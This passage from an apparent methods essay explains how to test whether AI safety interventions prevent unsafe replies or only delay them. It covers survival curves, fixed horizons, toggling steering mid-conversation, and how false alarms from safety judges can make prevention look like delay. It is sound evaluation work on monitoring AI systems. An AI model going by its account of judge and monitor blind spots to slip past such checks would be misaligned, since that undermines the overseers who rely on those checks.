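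The study also reports a restricted mean survival time, the average number of steps without a failure up to the horizon, of 16.5 out of 20 steps. This average is a convenient summary, but it can rise whether failures are delayed or prevented. The table gives the restricted mean survival time for the three invented interventions introduced at the beginning, along with the share of the untreated model's failures that each has prevented by a given length. Intervention A halves the hazard throughout. B and C block all failures for 500 tokens, after which the hazard rises above normal under B and returns to normal under C.

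| | Prevented by 500 tokens | By 1,000 | By 2,000 | Average failure-free length, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | – | – | – | 1,280 tokens |
| A | 47% | 44% | 38% | 1,590 |
| B | 100% | 28% | 0% | 1,470 |
| C | 100% | 44% | 16% | 1,570 |

Judged by the average, A and C look almost equally good, and B looks clearly better than no intervention, even though it has prevented no failures by 2,000 tokens. The share of failures prevented at each length shows the difference.

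One of the two studies counts wrong answers to exam-style questions, and the other defines failure as eating an imaginary marshmallow too soon, so neither measures harmful output. They compare models and prompts, not the same model with and without a safety intervention. *SaFeR-Steer* does apply Kaplan–Meier analysis to unsafe replies before and after training, but only up to turn 10.

### A test that could detect a delay

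The treated and untreated models should receive the same prompts, including any follow-up messages, because what those messages say can matter more than the number of turns. In *TAF-MED*, conversations that began safely turned unsafe at the second turn 79.9% of the time when the user compared themselves with other people, but 21.5% of the time when the user asked about pharmacies or obtaining the drug. The best evidence would come from both a fixed script, to isolate the effect of the intervention, and a simulated user who reacts to each reply, to see whether that effect holds under realistic pressure.

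Both models also need the same length limit. If the untreated model may write 2,000 tokens and the treated one only 500, the treated model will seem safer simply because it stops earlier. The limit should be at least as long as the longest answers and conversations the finished product allows.

Evaluators should choose several horizons before they see any results, for example turns 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Someone who chooses afterwards can nearly always find a horizon that makes the intervention look good. At each horizon, evaluators should report the cumulative failure rates with and without the intervention, and the difference between them with its uncertainty. If the difference shrinks towards zero at later horizons, the intervention is delaying failures. If the difference persists, the intervention has prevented failures at least up to the last horizon.

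Harmless requests at the same positions control for a general decline in ability and for a growing tendency to refuse everything. The best controls are harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything containing an alarming word will fail them.

Each prompt also needs several samples, because a model that picks tokens at random may fail on one attempt and not on the next. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) applies survival analysis to the number of attempts a prompt takes to produce an unsafe answer. If the chance of an unsafe answer is one in a million per attempt, ten attempts will almost certainly produce none, and the prompt is censored at ten. Like Leak@k, which measures how often unlearned facts reappear, this method counts separate attempts, so it can't show whether a failure comes late in an answer.

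Repeated samples also help when the pooled hazard falls only because the riskiest prompts drop out. With enough samples of each prompt, the evaluator can estimate a separate hazard curve for each one, and changes in the mix of prompts can't affect those curves.

Taking more samples per prompt is not a substitute for using more prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to fail or succeed together. If the correlation between them is 0.2, then 50 samples of each of 20 prompts give about as much information about the average failure rate as 93 independent answers, because 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 93. An evaluator who treats them as 1,000 independent answers will report a confidence interval about three times too narrow.

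### Switching the intervention off partway

An intervention can work directly on the current reply, or indirectly through the safe text it has already produced. To separate these effects, an evaluator can switch the intervention on or off partway through a conversation. For steering, this takes changing one setting, but the software should also recompute the cached keys and values for the earlier text, because they otherwise retain traces of the steering. For fine-tuning and unlearning, the evaluator can switch between the original and modified models by giving the conversation so far to the other model to continue.

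This makes four kinds of conversation. The table shows invented failure rates for turns 11 to 20.

| | Intervention on for turns 11–20 | Off for turns 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| On for turns 1–10 | 10% | 35% |
| Off for turns 1–10 | 15% | 50% |

Here the intervention works mostly on the current reply. Using it in the later turns lowers the failure rate by 25 to 35 points, while using it in the earlier turns lowers the rate by 5 to 15. If the rate in the top right had been 12%, the earlier safe replies would have accounted for most of the reduction, and an operator could have stopped steering after turn 10. If the rate in the bottom left had been 48%, the intervention would have needed a safe start to work, and turning it on later would not have helped.

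The comparison is fair only if all four groups use the same prompts. The model will fail in some conversations before turn 10, more often without the intervention, and the conversations that remain will tend to have easier prompts. To address this, the evaluator can keep only the prompts for which both versions of the model reached turn 10 safely, but the results then apply only to those prompts.

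A rise in failures after the intervention is switched off means that the protection ends with it. The rise alone does not show that the intervention only delays failures, because an operator who leaves it on may never see them. To find out whether failures are only delayed while the intervention stays on, the evaluator has to compare conversations that had it throughout with those that never had it.

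### False alarms add up

Long tests need a more accurate judge than short ones. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. In a conversation of 50 safe turns, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%,

if the errors are independent. They often aren't. A judge that dislikes a certain phrase will flag the same few conversations again and again, and the share it wrongly flags will be lower. In the extreme case, where it flags every reply in 1% of conversations and none in the rest, it is only 1%.

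False alarms raise the measured failure rates of both models, and they can also make prevention look like delay. Suppose that by turn 50 the untreated model has actually failed in 40% of conversations and the treated model in 5%, so the intervention has prevented seven out of eight failures. With independent false alarms at 1% per turn, the evaluator would record failures in 1 − 0.60 × 0.605 = 64% of the untreated model's conversations and 1 − 0.95 × 0.605 = 43% of the treated model's. The intervention would then seem to prevent only a third of failures. False alarms would have made little difference at turn 1, so the benefit appears to wear off even though the model hasn't changed.

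Current guards make more errors than the judge in this example. Across six benchmarks, the released version of HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of unsafe answers and flagged 14.3% of safe ones. If false alarms were independent and occurred at that 14.3% rate, the guard would flag at least one answer in 79% of safe ten-turn conversations. Ordinary conversations would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the benchmarks contain many borderline answers. Lenin and colleagues also examined 3,107 errors by an intermediate version and attributed 19.4% of them to wrong benchmark labels rather than to the guard.

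A judge can also record the onset of failure too late, if it misses the first unsafe reply and catches the next one. If the treated model's unsafe replies are subtler than the untreated model's, the judge will miss more of them, and the intervention will seem to delay failures that began just as early.

The simplest remedy is to have a person check the reply that triggered the first alarm in each conversation, and move on to the next alarm if that one was false. This takes far less work than reading every turn, but it doesn't catch failures the judge missed. The evaluator can also run the judge on long conversations that are known to be safe. If 60.5% of these get through 50 turns without an alarm, dividing the treated model's recorded survival of 57.5% by 60.5% recovers the true 95%. This correction assumes the judge raises false alarms at the same rate on the test conversations as on the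 safe ones.

### No failures among the last 30

A curve that becomes flat near the end of a long test is weak evidence that the danger has passed if few conversations are left. If 30 are left and the true failure rate is 9.5%, there is still a 5% chance that none of them fails, since 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which deals with side effects in small medical trials, gives the general formula for this 95% upper limit on the rate as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n cases without an event. A common shortcut, the rule of three, uses 3/n instead, which gives 10% for 30 cases. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

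How strongly the lack of failures in the 30 conversations counts against a delay depends on how long the evaluator watched. If the conversations lasted only one more turn, the hazard could still be nearly 10% per turn, and 20 further turns at that hazard would bring failures in almost 90% of them. If they lasted ten more turns, the evaluator has seen 300 safe turns. Assuming a constant hazard, the upper limit is then about 1% per turn, which could still produce failures in 40% of conversations over the next 50 turns. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drugs, recommending that reviewers check how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long before interpreting a count of zero.

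By the same arithmetic, ruling out a hazard above 1% at turn 50 takes about 300 conversations that reach that turn, with no failures there. If four out of five conversations end or fail earlier, an evaluator needs to start about 1,500 with the treated model and at least as many with the untreated one.
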